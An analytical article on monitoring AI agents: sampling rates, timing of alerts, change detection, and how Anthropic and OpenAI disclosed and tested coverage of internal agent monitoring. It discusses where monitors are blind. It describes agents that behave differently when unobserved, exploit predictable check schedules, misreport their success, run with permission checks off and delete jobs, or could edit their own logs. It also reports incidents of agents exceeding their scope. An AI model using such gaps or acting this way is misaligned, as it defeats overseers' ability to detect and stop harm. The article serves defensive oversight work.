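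Using fewer particles makes the filter faster but less accurate. With 1,000 particles, the estimate for the ten-event gap would typically be within about 0.006 of the true 0.037. With 100, it would take a tenth of the work but typically be within only about 0.019. Kalajdzic and colleagues report that the particle filter was more accurate in tests than the exact and precomputed methods. That is surprising for a method based on random samples, and it may depend on how they set up the comparison.

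Estimating the probability of a rare violation requires many more particles. If the true probability were 1 in 100,000, a set of 1,000 particles would contain no violating particle 99 percent of the time, and the estimate would then be zero.

The paper also introduces peek events, which are low-resource checks on part of the system's state at the end of a gap. One reliable peek can give the monitor more information than a much better model of the gap. For an agent, a peek might check when the password file was last opened. In the ten-event example, if the file hasn't been opened and it is the only secret, the probability of a violation drops from 0.037 to zero. If the agent has opened it, the probability rises to about 0.20.

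### Using these methods on AI agents

None of these experiments involved a language-model agent. For such an agent, the compute problem would mostly disappear, because the update takes far less arithmetic than running a language model. With six hidden states and three automaton states, a straightforward update takes a few hundred multiplications per event. A language model with 4 billion parameters takes about 10 trillion operations to read the 1,250 tokens of an average action in the running example. The monitor can therefore do the exact calculation unless modeling the agent requires a huge number of states.

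Getting a good model of the agent is harder. An organisation could take completely logged runs, label each step as reading a secret, sending something out or doing neither, and estimate the probabilities from the labels. Estimating a probability of 0.02 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 4,900 independent events, or 123 runs of 40 actions. Steps in the same run tend to resemble one another, so more runs would be needed in practice, but most organisations could collect enough.

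Harmful runs are so rare that this sample would probably contain none. The estimate would then be the probability that a typical agent broke the rule in the gap, but an agent that had just followed a planted instruction could be far more likely to have broken it. Recorded attacks from tests could supply the data to model hijacked agents as a separate hidden state, though someone would still have to guess how often real agents enter that state.

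The model of the agent also goes out of date when the organisation replaces the language model, changes the prompt or adds a tool. Suppose a new version sends data out at 10 percent of steps instead of 5 percent. After ten unseen events, the true probability of a violation is 0.066, but the old model gives 0.037. If the agent had already read a secret, the true probability is 0.65, but the old model gives 0.40. The organisation can detect the change by comparing how often each kind of event occurs in fully observed runs before and after the update. Until it has relearned the probabilities, the list of possible states is safer to use because it doesn't depend on them.

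A more serious problem arises if an agent behaves differently when it isn't being observed. The model learns from observed runs, so it fills every gap with observed behaviour. Suppose an agent recognises when it is in a gap, and at each step there it reads secrets with probability 0.2 and sends with probability 0.5. The true probability of a violation after ten events is 0.82, but the monitor still calculates 0.037. More training data from observed runs wouldn't reveal the error. Peeks would help because they provide evidence from the gap, as long as the agent can't tamper with what they check.

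Logging every event and choosing afterwards what to read avoids this problem. The estimates still help decide which skipped events to go back to. Reading a gap of ten skipped actions takes 12,500 tokens, which costs 2.5 cents with the strong monitor, so a dollar pays for 40 gaps. With the invented probabilities above, a monitor that recognises every violation it reads would find about 1.5 violations in 40 gaps chosen with no sign of trouble. Choosing gaps that end just before a send would raise that to about 7, counting violations that the send itself completes. If the agent had already read a secret before each gap, the monitor would find about 16.

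## How late a check may come

Reading a skipped stretch of the log later can reveal that an agent leaked data, but it can't undo the leak. To stop a harm, an organisation needs an alert within the harm window, before the agent completes the harmful action. A monitor with high recall can still raise most of its alerts after that window has closed.

### The chance of an alert in time

The earlier detection formula also applies to the steps of a single run. If a monitor checks each step with probability s, starting with the first harmful one, and recognises the harm with probability r, the chance of an alert within w steps is:

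1 − (1 − sr)^w

If the monitor samples 20 percent of steps (s = 0.2) and each check has an 80 percent chance of detecting the problem (r = 0.8), the chance of catching it in time is 0.83 for a window of ten steps and 0.29 for a window of two. Raising that chance to 0.95 requires sampling 32 percent of steps for the ten-step window and 97 percent for the two-step window. Sampling can therefore work for slow harms, but the monitor has to check almost every step to catch fast ones reliably.

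The formula assumes that evidence of the harm stays visible at every later step and that the checks are independent. If only one step shows the harm and the monitor reads single steps, the chance of catching it is 0.16 no matter how long the window is. Giving the monitor the history at each check avoids this problem. If the monitor has a blind spot, its checks aren't independent, and a longer window doesn't help.

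Evenly spaced checks do better than random ones. If the monitor checks every fifth step, a ten-step window always contains two checks, and the chance of an alert rises from 0.83 to 0.96. For a two-step window, it rises only from 0.29 to 0.32. But anyone who notices one check knows that the next four steps will go unchecked.

Slow verdicts shorten the useful part of the window. If a verdict arrives three steps after the step it concerns, a random check can help in only seven steps of a ten-step window, and the chance that it does falls to 0.70. If the window is two steps long, every verdict arrives too late to help.

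### When monitors raise their first flag

Pramod and colleagues labelled harm windows in a benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts. In 1,164 of them, a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests, and in half of these the user also makes unrelated requests. In another 1,881, the agent obeys an instruction planted in a tool result. The remaining transcripts are harmless or end with the agent refusing.

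For the split tasks, Claude Opus 5 picked the start of each window without seeing the attacker's stated goal. It could choose only messages in which the agent announces a tool call, because a flag raised later cannot stop the call.

The median window was 10 messages for split tasks and 2 for planted instructions. Some split tasks had windows of up to 60 messages, but no planted instruction had one longer than 3.

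A step usually spans several messages, as the agent announces an action, makes the call and receives the result, and then the user often writes again. A typical ten-message window therefore contains three of the agent's steps, and a two-message window contains one. If the monitor in the formula checks a random fifth of the agent's steps, it has a 0.41 chance of raising an alert in time for the median split task and a 0.16 chance for the median planted instruction.

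Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations without sampling. Fourteen used prompts for general language models, and three used ready-made safety classifiers. The table shows results for four of the prompts on the model Gemma 4, with thresholds that flagged at most 10 percent of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks flagged | First flag in window | Planted instructions flagged | First flag in window |
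|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Whole conversation | 96% | 17% | No usable threshold | No usable threshold |
| Agent's current action, given the history | 94% | 43% | 100% | 95% |
| Suspicious quotes from the history | 93% | 50% | 100% | 90% |

Timing was a similar problem for the other configurations. Four of the 14 prompts could not stay within the false positive limit on split tasks. The other ten flagged 78 to 96 percent of the harmful transcripts, but only 6 to 50 percent inside the window. The safety classifiers flagged 69 to 89 percent of the split tasks that had no unrelated requests, but only 27 to 46 percent inside the window.

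For planted instructions, it mattered most whether the monitor judged the conversation or the agent's actions. The harmless transcripts also contained planted text, which the agent ignored. Monitors that judged the conversation reacted to that text whether or not the agent obeyed it, while the four prompts that judged the agent's actions usually distinguished obeyed instructions from ignored ones. The safety classifiers flagged only 24 to 52 percent of these attacks.

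The percentages in the table are somewhat inflated, because each uses the threshold that gives the best result on the test transcripts. When the researchers fixed the threshold beforehand, the monitor that judged the agent's current action first flagged inside the window in 21 percent of split tasks. It flagged 74 percent too early and less than 1 percent too late, and it never flagged 4 percent. The researchers tested six prompts on two models, and late flags never exceeded 3 percent.

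Many early flags were reasonable. Of the 21 that the researchers examined, 18 concerned preparation, such as drafting a phishing email or searching for a target's credentials. Two concerned steps that were already harmful, and one was a mistake. The start of a window is also partly a matter of judgment, since a second model chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts. When the researchers started every window four messages earlier, the share of split tasks flagged in time rose by 14 to 27 percentage points.

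The value of an early flag depends on what the organisation does with it. Stopping a run because the agent drafted a suspicious email would sometimes interrupt legitimate security training. Checking every later step of that run is a small burden by comparison, and it puts the monitor in place before any harm begins.

Late flags were rare because the monitors checked every step. With sampling, many timely flags would come late or not at all. The monitor listed at 95 percent in the table would catch only about 19 percent of planted instructions in time if it checked a random fifth of the agent's steps.

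### Whether StepShield's saving survives

*StepShield* tests the timing of flags on 9,429 coding-agent trajectories, which GPT-4o and Claude 3 generated from 127 incident patterns. In each harmful trajectory, a label marks the first step that goes beyond the task. The early intervention rate is the share of detected harmful trajectories in which the first flag comes at that step or up to three steps later, so earlier flags don't count.

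The early intervention rate leaves out harmful runs that the monitor never flags. Multiplying it by recall gives the share of all harmful runs that the monitor flags in time, shown in the last column. The results come from 108 harmful and 108 harmless runs based on incident patterns that the developers did not use to build the monitors.

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs flagged in time |
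|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86% | 78% | 0.23 | 20% |
| 23 types of behavioural rule | 24% | 25% | 0.08 | 2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95% | 6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| Cascade of text patterns and GPT-4.1-mini | 76% | 44% | 0.40 | 30% |

A monitor that flagged every run at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 0.24. The text patterns therefore did no better than chance, and the behavioural rules did worse. On average, the patterns raised their first flag five steps before anything harmful happened, because they matched harmless code.

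In the cascade, the text patterns give each step a confidence score. A high score flags the step, a low score clears it, and GPT-4.1-mini judges only the steps in between. The patterns settled 74.2 percent of steps without a model, which cut the cost of checking 1,000 steps from $0.30 to about $0.08. The saving stayed between 73 and 75 percent when the share of harmful runs varied from 1 to 20 percent.

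The cascade saves model calls, but its detection is much worse. For the same money, GPT-4.1-mini could check every step in a random 26 percent of runs. This would flag about 22 percent of harmful runs in time, fewer than the cascade's 30 percent, but it would raise false alarms on only 1.4 percent of harmless runs, compared with 44 percent for the cascade.

Those false alarms cost more than the cascade saves. The benchmark's runs average 12.7 steps, so checking 1,000 harmless runs costs $3.81 with GPT-4.1-mini alone and $0.98 with the cascade. The cascade therefore saves $2.83 but produces about 390 more false alarms. The organisation loses money if each one costs more than 0.7 cents to handle, and at the running example's $10 per review they would cost about $3,900.

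OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more expensive but a better buy. At $0.40 per 1,000 steps, it also flagged about 85 percent of harmful runs in time, while wrongly flagging only 0.9 percent of harmless runs. Over 1,000 harmless runs, it would cost $1.27 more and raise nearly 50 fewer false alarms.

Much of the cascade's poor performance comes from letting the text patterns raise alarms by themselves. Sending every match to the model would remove many false alarms but require more model calls. It still wouldn't catch harmful steps that the patterns clear. The cascade flagged 76 percent of harmful runs and the model alone flagged 95 percent, so the patterns probably cleared many steps that the model would have flagged. A safer design would let rules clear only actions that can do little damage, such as reading a public file.

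The results depend heavily on the test set. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the model wrongly flagged 36 percent of harmless runs and the cascade 26 percent, so the cascade would have saved reviewers' time as well as compute. *StepShield* attributes the difference to the incident patterns in that set, which the developers had also used to build the text patterns. The smaller set is therefore the fairer test, but it has only 108 harmless runs, and an organisation should repeat the comparison on its own traffic.

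Three steps may also be too generous a deadline, because a flag raised two steps after an agent has wiped a database counts as early intervention but doesn't prevent the loss. On the larger set, shortening the deadline to one step lowered the model's early intervention rate from 0.59 to 0.34. The rate was also lower for longer runs. It was 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps and 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20, and the running example's agents take 40 actions.

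### Checking more often as evidence builds up

A monitor can read a sample of steps while a run looks normal and every step once the run looks suspicious. Statisticians have studied this kind of monitoring as quickest change detection with a limited number of observations. A stream of measurements changes its behaviour at an unknown time, and the aim is to detect the change quickly without too many false alarms. For an agent, the measurements could be a monitor's verdicts on single steps, and the change could be the agent starting to follow a planted instruction.

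The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. It keeps a running total C of the evidence for a change:

new C = max(0, C + log(g(x) / f(x)))

Here x is the latest observation, and f(x) and g(x) are its probabilities before and after the change. The method raises an alarm when C passes a threshold D.

Suppose a monitor flags 1 percent of ordinary steps and 50 percent of the steps a hijacked agent takes. Each flag adds log(0.5 / 0.01), or 3.91, to a running score, and each clear verdict subtracts 0.68. An alarm threshold of 9.21 keeps false alarms at least 10,000 steps apart on average. If the score starts at zero, three flags raise an alarm as long as no more than three clear verdicts come between them. Six clear verdicts erase a single false flag.

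The threshold is the logarithm of the average gap between false alarms, so making false alarms much rarer adds little delay. In this example, making them 40 times rarer would add only about two steps.

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) adapts CUSUM to use fewer observations. This version lets the running total fall below zero and skips observations while it is negative. Each skipped step adds a small constant μ to the total, and observation resumes when the total is back at zero. Stronger evidence that nothing has changed therefore leads to a longer pause.

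With μ = 0.171 in the example, a verdict of "clear" when the total is zero lowers it to −0.68, and the monitor skips the next four steps. It reads about a fifth of all steps while nothing looks wrong. A flag raises the total to 3.91, and the monitor then reads every step until it raises an alarm or the total comes back down.

In this invented example, the alarm comes on average about 6 steps after the first hijacked step if the monitor reads everything, about 13 with the adaptive method, and about 30 if the monitor reads a random fifth of steps. The adaptive method raises the alarm sooner than random sampling because it makes its extra checks where it has already seen something suspicious.

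Banerjee and Veeravalli prove that, at any given threshold, their method's average delay exceeds CUSUM's by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the threshold, even for the worst possible change time. Skipping observations doesn't raise the false alarm rate, because the adaptive total never exceeds the CUSUM total. As the organisation demands ever rarer false alarms, both delays keep growing, and the constant becomes a negligible share of them.

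That guarantee is little help when the harm window is short, because the constant can be large and grows as the monitor reads less. In the simulations, reading half of the observations added only a small delay, but reading a quarter added about six steps. A stricter guarantee, which also covers the worst possible observations before the change, requires a limit on how many steps the monitor may skip in a row.

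An earlier version of the method uses a known probability that the change will happen at any given step. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), in one setting its detection delay stayed within 10 percent of the full method's while it used less than half of the observations.

These methods require the distribution of observations both before and after the change. An organisation can estimate the first from ordinary runs, but it rarely knows how its monitor will score the next attack. *Robust Quickest Change Detection with Sampling Control* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) requires only a family of possible distributions after the change. The paper designs its method for the member that is hardest to detect and proves that the method then detects the others too. This works only if the family has such a member and includes the distribution that the actual attack produces.

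Applying the mathematics to agents also requires assuming that successive verdicts are independent, which they often aren't. The method suits long incidents best, since a delay of 13 steps is short in a run of hundreds of actions. Even then, it fails if the monitor flags an attack no more often than ordinary work, as may have happened in the Anthropic incident with a 1 percent flagging rate.

Waiting for evidence to accumulate doesn't suit short windows. In the example, an alarm requires at least three flags, so even a monitor that read every step would raise an alarm within a three-step window only one time in eight. For a single dangerous action, one flag has to be enough to trigger a response.

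An attacker who knows the rule could also act just after a clear verdict, when the monitor is about to skip four steps. Randomizing the length of the pauses would make this harder. Unlike a physical sensor, an agent monitor can go back and read what it skipped, because the skipped steps are still in the log. If it does this after the first flag, which takes about 8 steps on average in the example, it would often have enough evidence to raise an alarm at once.

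### Blocking, checking within minutes, or reviewing later

How late a check may come depends on how quickly the harm happens and whether anyone can undo it.

| Timing of the check | Harm it can still prevent | Harm it comes too late for |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action | A single irreversible act, such as sending secrets, paying a fraudster or deleting the only copy of a file | None, if the monitor recognises the action |
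| Within minutes | The rest of a slow harm, such as a phishing campaign, a break-in or the misuse of company computers to mine cryptocurrency | The first email, payment or deletion |
| Hours or days later | Repeat attacks, and the use of stolen passwords that nobody has tried yet | Most of the original harm |

Pramod and colleagues give stolen data as an example of something that cannot be taken back, so when an agent is about to send data outside, the check has to happen before the data is sent. Since the monitor has only that one step in which to stop the agent, it should check every such action rather than a sample.

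Waiting for a check to finish can add little delay. In the StepShield tests, GPT-4.1-mini took 0.71 seconds per check when it saw the five preceding steps. At that speed, checking every action in a 40-action run would add about 28 seconds, while checking only four actions that could do irreversible damage would add about 3. When the model saw the whole history, each check took 0.85 seconds and the timing of its detections was slightly worse, although seeing the history improved detection in the tests by Pramod and colleagues.

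Whether the running example's budget can cover this depends largely on the model. With caching, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $220,000 a month to read the full history at every action, eleven times the budget. Claude Haiku 5.5 would cost about $16,000, before counting its written verdicts. The remaining $4,000 would pay for Sonnet to read up to 80,000 finished runs at the half-price batch rate. Using both models this way looks like a good plan if Haiku recognises most of the dangerous actions, which the organisation would have to test.

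False alarms matter more when a flag blocks something, because each one interrupts a harmless run. Asking the user to confirm could resolve many of them quickly, but it wouldn't help when the user is the attacker.

Checks within minutes suit harms that take many steps. In the phishing run described at the start, 43 messages separate the agent's agreement to send the emails from the theft of the data. An alert a few steps after the first email couldn't have recalled that email, but could have stopped the login and the theft. The same steps may take an hour if a person types each request, but could take seconds if a script sends them. An agent that acts every ten seconds completes a three-step harm in half a minute, long before a five-minute check.

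Later review can still limit the damage, because staff can change exposed passwords, close the attacker's account and search stored logs for similar runs. It also lets the monitor read the complete run, including consequences that no one could have seen at the time.

An organisation can also give itself more time by making actions reversible. If it holds agents' outgoing email for ten minutes, a check can take almost that long and still stop a leak. Keeping deleted files for a month means even a weekly review can catch a harmful deletion in time to restore the files.

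## Testing a monitoring system and reporting its coverage

The running example assumes that the log is complete, that the strong monitor has a recall of 0.8, and that someone acts on its flags. Any of these assumptions may be false in a real system. Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed a good deal about how they monitor the agents their own employees use, and their figures show how much a coverage claim depends on the details behind it.

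### Anthropic's sampling rates

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has an appendix on monitoring inside the company. The blogger thezvi (2026) quotes its main passages in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The figures describe the system up to mid-July and cover most internal users.

Anthropic used two monitors to check records after the fact. One ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and read only the agent's outputs, including its reasoning. The other ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and also read the prompts, which normally contain the earlier steps of a run.

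| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Sampling rate | Chance of sampling at least one of 40 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | No subsampling | 1 |
| Outputs with reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 0.87 |
| Calls that might take an impactful action, from the most common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | over 0.99 |
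| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 0.08 |
| All traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently | 0.01 |

The last column is a calculation for a run of 40 model calls, all of the same type and sampled independently. At a 5 percent sampling rate, the monitor will probably read at least one call from the run. But if only one call shows the harm, the monitor still has only a 5 percent chance of reading that call.

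The monitor in the first row isn't given the user's request or the tools' output, so its coverage is less complete than it looks. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, a monitor without that context caught fewer split tasks. Anthropic partly compensates by sending the second monitor everything the first one flags.

About half of the tokens from common agent software reach the second monitor at some point, according to the ai.rud.is commentary. That is more than the 25 percent sampling rate, probably because each prompt repeats the history, so the monitor can read an earlier step when it samples a later call. If four later calls in a run are eligible for sampling, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68.

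Some non-coding use gets no offline monitoring, although Anthropic logs most of it. Anthropic acknowledges that an AI with enough awareness of its situation could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When it asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they didn't mention these. This is only mildly reassuring, because a model might know of a weakness without mentioning it, or come across one while working.

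thezvi argues that every output should have some random chance of a check, however harmless it seems, so that no zone is completely safe. The 0.02 percent layer comes close to this, but Anthropic doesn't apply it consistently.

A second stage filters the flags, and researchers review about 50 trajectories a week. According to thezvi, the filter cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the true positives. If nearly all flags are false, 50 flags a week after filtering would mean roughly 9,250 before it. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take about 1,540 hours a week, or nearly 40 people working full-time.

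Anthropic clearly needs some filter, but losing more than half of the real cases is a serious drawback. thezvi worries less about random losses than about systematic ones, which would hide the same kind of behaviour every time. Reviewers could check for this by using a few of their 50 weekly reviews on randomly chosen flags that the filter dropped.

### Changes since the August report

In an April update on alignment risk, Anthropic said it hoped to improve the coverage of its internal monitoring. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents running on its frontier models. It had also built a real-time classifier for test environments. If a model aggressively probes the environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

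These are substantial improvements, and the real-time classifier can prevent harm that an offline monitor could only detect afterward. But the announcement gave no new sampling rates. The rate for "most other" use could now be 1 percent or 100 percent, so a reader can't update the table.

The company also admitted that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. A table of rates for employees' agents would not have shown this, because the evaluations were a separate source of traffic.

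### OpenAI's 99.9 percent

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its strongest model read 99.9 percent of the company's internal coding traffic. It had monitored tens of millions of trajectories, and about 1,000 had led to moderate-severity alerts.

That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 trajectories. In Zhang's study for Transluce, coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 percent of sessions. The two studies covered different agents and counted different things, so the figures don't contradict each other. OpenAI's agents may have behaved better, its threshold for an alert may have been higher, or its monitor may have missed a lot, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts.

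*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes three weeks of outside testing at OpenAI, with access to the company's code, monitor prompts and staff. One main aim was to estimate how much of the company's agent activity the system monitored. METR estimated that the system covered roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agentic traffic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

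Both figures can be right, because OpenAI's was a share of coding traffic and METR's was a share of agentic traffic. They also describe different dates, March and July. But a reader who applied the 99.9 percent figure to all OpenAI's agents would expect one trajectory in a thousand to go unread, while METR's estimate implies 60 to 250 in a thousand.

OpenAI was already expanding the system during the exercise, and Rein and Kaufman did not evaluate the changes, so their estimate can't be used as the current coverage. The estimate's wide range also suggests that coverage is hard to measure even for people with access to the code.

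Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of risks from the agents that AI companies use internally. Comparable sampling rates for Google and Meta do not appear to be public.

### Agents outside the log

A sampling rate applies only to traffic that reaches the sampler. One of the failures Anthropic disclosed involved an employee whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored offline. According to the ai.rud.is commentary, the employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs.

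There was no log that could have revealed the deletion, so Anthropic found out only because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it can't confirm this without a record. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely stop agents from skipping the permission checks. But when it published the August report, its offline monitoring still didn't cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

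Such a gap may barely affect the average. Suppose the organisation in the running example discovers another 50,000 runs a month that it never logged. Its 200,000 readings then cover 19 percent of all runs instead of 20. But if half of the harmful runs are among those 50,000, the chance of flagging a randomly chosen harmful run is 0.08 instead of 0.16.

### A classifier that stopped counting

The second failure lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. During that time, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where outside contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking. The setting also stopped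 the system from recording flags or sending them to reviewers.

A working classifier produces some false alarms, so a complete absence of flags is suspicious, though to someone counting flags this would have looked like a period without misuse. The traffic averaged about 400,000 exchanges a day. If the classifier flagged 0.05 percent of harmless exchanges, the rate Cunningham and colleagues measured for a later system, it would have raised about 200 false alarms a day. An alert for any day with no flags would have revealed the fault almost at once.

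That alert would have to count flags separately for each source of traffic. If the organisation had counted only the total, the usual flags from customers' traffic could have hidden the lack of flags from the contractors' traffic.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a language model check the transcripts it had kept. The model flagged 62 transcripts that were not from authorised attack tests, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. This evidence is useful, but its strength depends on the model's recall and on which transcripts Anthropic had kept. The company also changed its February rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to thezvi.

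### Replaying past incidents

An organisation can test its monitors on past incidents, as Anthropic did with three of its four break-ins during hacking exercises. The table shows the share of the agent's actions that each monitor flagged or would have blocked.

| Monitor | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for cyber misuse, judging actions alone | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
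| Auto mode for coding agents | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged the run after the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers look best, but they may have reacted to the exercise rather than the break-in. When their input included the instructions, they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, long before the models attacked real companies. When it included only the actions, they still flagged many steps that came before the models reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking tests because they flag too much there. A tester should therefore also run a monitor on similar exercises in which nothing went wrong, to check whether it detects the harm itself.

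Auto mode asks the user for approval after it blocks three actions in a row. If blocks were independent, it would ask after about 7 actions on average for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the internal research model. Real blocks probably cluster, so the 3,100 figure could be much lower. But the longest incident run had only about 2,000 actions, and an automated test may have nobody present to answer the request.

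Anthropic suggests that auto mode did poorly on the internal research model because the model's run looked like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor had instructions not to block intended exercise activities. A rule that prevents false alarms can therefore also cause misses.

A replay also can't show what the agent would have done after a block, so Anthropic restarted the models from blocked actions in a small number of trials. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, whereas Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Two monitors that block the same share of actions could therefore prevent very different amounts of harm.

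An agent's reasoning can mislead the offline monitor, as it did with Mythos 5, or contain the only sign of harm, as with the internal research model. The monitor could read each run twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and flag the run if it finds harm either time. This would have caught all three of these incidents.

But if the second reading cost as much as the first, the $20,000 budget in the running example would cover 10 percent of runs instead of 20. This would halve the chance of detecting harm that either reading alone would find. It makes more sense to reserve double readings for high-risk runs and to use planted cases to measure how often the two readings disagree.

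Anthropic also reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It built them after discovering the first three incidents, so this result doesn't show that they would catch a new kind of problem. The company has since added an offline classifier that checks its internal traffic specifically for incidents of this kind.

### Listing the traffic

A test of the whole system should begin with a list of everything that runs agents. The list has to come from records that don't depend on the monitoring system, such as the provider's bills and inventories of model access keys and of the machines that run agents. A list taken from the monitoring log would omit anything whose traffic the log misses.

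In the running example, agents make 40 million calls a month. If the provider bills the organisation for 42 million, the log is missing two million calls, or about 50,000 runs. Someone then has to find out who made those calls. A company that runs models on its own hardware can compare its log with its servers' counts instead.

For each source, the list should give the number of runs, whether the log records them, which monitor reads them and at what rate, and what the agents can change. It should also name someone who can confirm the entry. Test environments, contractors' platforms and agents started by other agents need their own rows, and an unmonitored source should be listed with a rate of zero.

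The organisation can then compare the intended reading rate with the actual one. If the system is meant to read 20 percent of the 50,000 production runs, the log should contain about 10,000 readings. Random variation would usually change that number by less than 200, so a count of 8,000 would suggest a fault.

### Planting harmful transcripts

Testers can use counts to confirm that the monitor reads what it should. They can measure how much harm it recognises by planting synthetic harmful transcripts and following each one until a reviewer reports it or it is lost at some stage.

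The transcripts should enter the pipeline at the same point as real traffic. Feeding them directly to the monitor would test its recall but would not have revealed Anthropic's unlogged agents or its disabled classifier, because both failures happened earlier in the pipeline. Any passwords and customers in the transcripts should be invented, and the planted commands should never run on live systems.

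Suppose an organisation plants 300 harmful transcripts and has the monitor read all of those that reach the log, so that random sampling doesn't leave too few to study. The results might look like this:

| Stage | Harmful transcripts remaining | Share kept at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 300 | |
| Recorded in the log | 285 | 95% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 228 | 80% |
| Kept by the filter for false positives | 114 | 50% |
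| Recognised by a reviewer | 103 | 90% |

The monitor's recall is 0.8, as the running example assumes, but only 34 percent of the planted cases produce a report. If the system normally reads a random 20 percent of runs, it has a 0.07 chance of reporting a given harmful run. Multiplying coverage by the monitor's recall alone gives 0.16, more than twice as high.

The table also shows that improving the filter would help most, so this organisation should do that before buying a better monitor. A perfect monitor would raise the overall share from 34 to 43 percent. A filter that kept 90 percent of true flags would raise it to 62 percent, though reviewers would probably have to read more false alarms.

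Reviewers need testing because they can dismiss correct flags. Anthropic found that people had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Reviewers could make the same mistake with flags on agents, especially when almost all the flags they see are false.

Testing 300 cases is enough to estimate the overall share of cases the system reports to within about five percentage points. Estimates for each kind of harm are much less precise. If the set contains ten kinds with 30 cases each, and the system reports all 30 of one kind, it could still be missing about 10 percent of such cases. In the running example, having the monitor read the 285 recorded transcripts would cost about $29. Reviewing the 114 that pass the filter would take 19 hours and cost $1,140.

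A good test set includes disguised versions of real incidents. It should also include pairs of transcripts with the same actions but different reasoning, so testers can see whether an innocent explanation changes the monitor's verdict. The set also needs harmless transcripts that look suspicious, such as authorised security tests, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

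Reviewers shouldn't know which transcripts are planted, but someone has to keep a list so that nobody closes a customer's account because of one. The organisation also has to remove planted cases from its estimates of real harm, where 300 of them would far outnumber the ten harmful runs in the example. Adding many planted cases at once would make reviewers unusually alert, so it is better to spread them over several months.

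The full test is worth repeating whenever the organisation changes the monitor, the agents or the filter. Between full tests, the organisation can send one obvious test case a week from each source to confirm that monitoring still works for that source. If Anthropic had done this on its contractors' platforms, it could have found the disabled classifier within about a week.

Planted cases cover only what the testers imagined. For example, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. Recall on planted cases therefore probably overstates recall on new kinds of harm. Outside experts may think of cases that insiders overlook. METR's *Updates* reports that stress tests by such experts found new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal monitoring.

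### Measuring the delay

A planted case can also show how long each stage takes if testers record when the harmful action happened, when the monitor flagged it, when a person began the review and when someone stopped the run.

*AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a real example from OpenAI in which an agent found a way to contact an outside chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that.

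The monitor accounted for at most 15 of about 168 minutes. A faster monitor would have saved little time, but giving the reviewer authority to pause the run immediately could have saved most of it. An agent that acts every ten seconds can take 900 actions in 2.5 hours. The delay may have been reasonable here, since stopping a harmless run has drawbacks, but an organisation that reported only the 15 minutes would mislead readers about how quickly it responded.

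The median response time can also hide the slowest responses. If 90 percent of planted cases get a response within 20 minutes and the rest wait until Monday morning, the median is still 20 minutes or less. Testers should plant some cases at night and on weekends, and report response times for the slowest tenth along with the median.

All these measurements depend on the log being genuine. Rein notes that AI systems still seem relatively bad at hiding their misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence. He argues that companies should prepare for this to change by treating everything an agent writes as untrusted and the systems that record and display it as security-critical. At a minimum, an agent shouldn't have permission to edit or delete its own record.

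### Whether to publish the rates

If a company says it monitors its agents but doesn't publish sampling rates, its statement could describe any row of Anthropic's table. Customers and lawmakers can't judge the claim, and nobody outside the company can tell whether coverage improves. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, made a similar complaint in a letter about Anthropic's first search for break-ins. The office asked what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Those were the right questions, because the fourth incident was in transcripts that the search had missed.

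Publication also invites useful criticism. For example, thezvi questioned the filter's loss of true positives and the exclusion of steps without tool calls, where a model might plan something or try to persuade a user.

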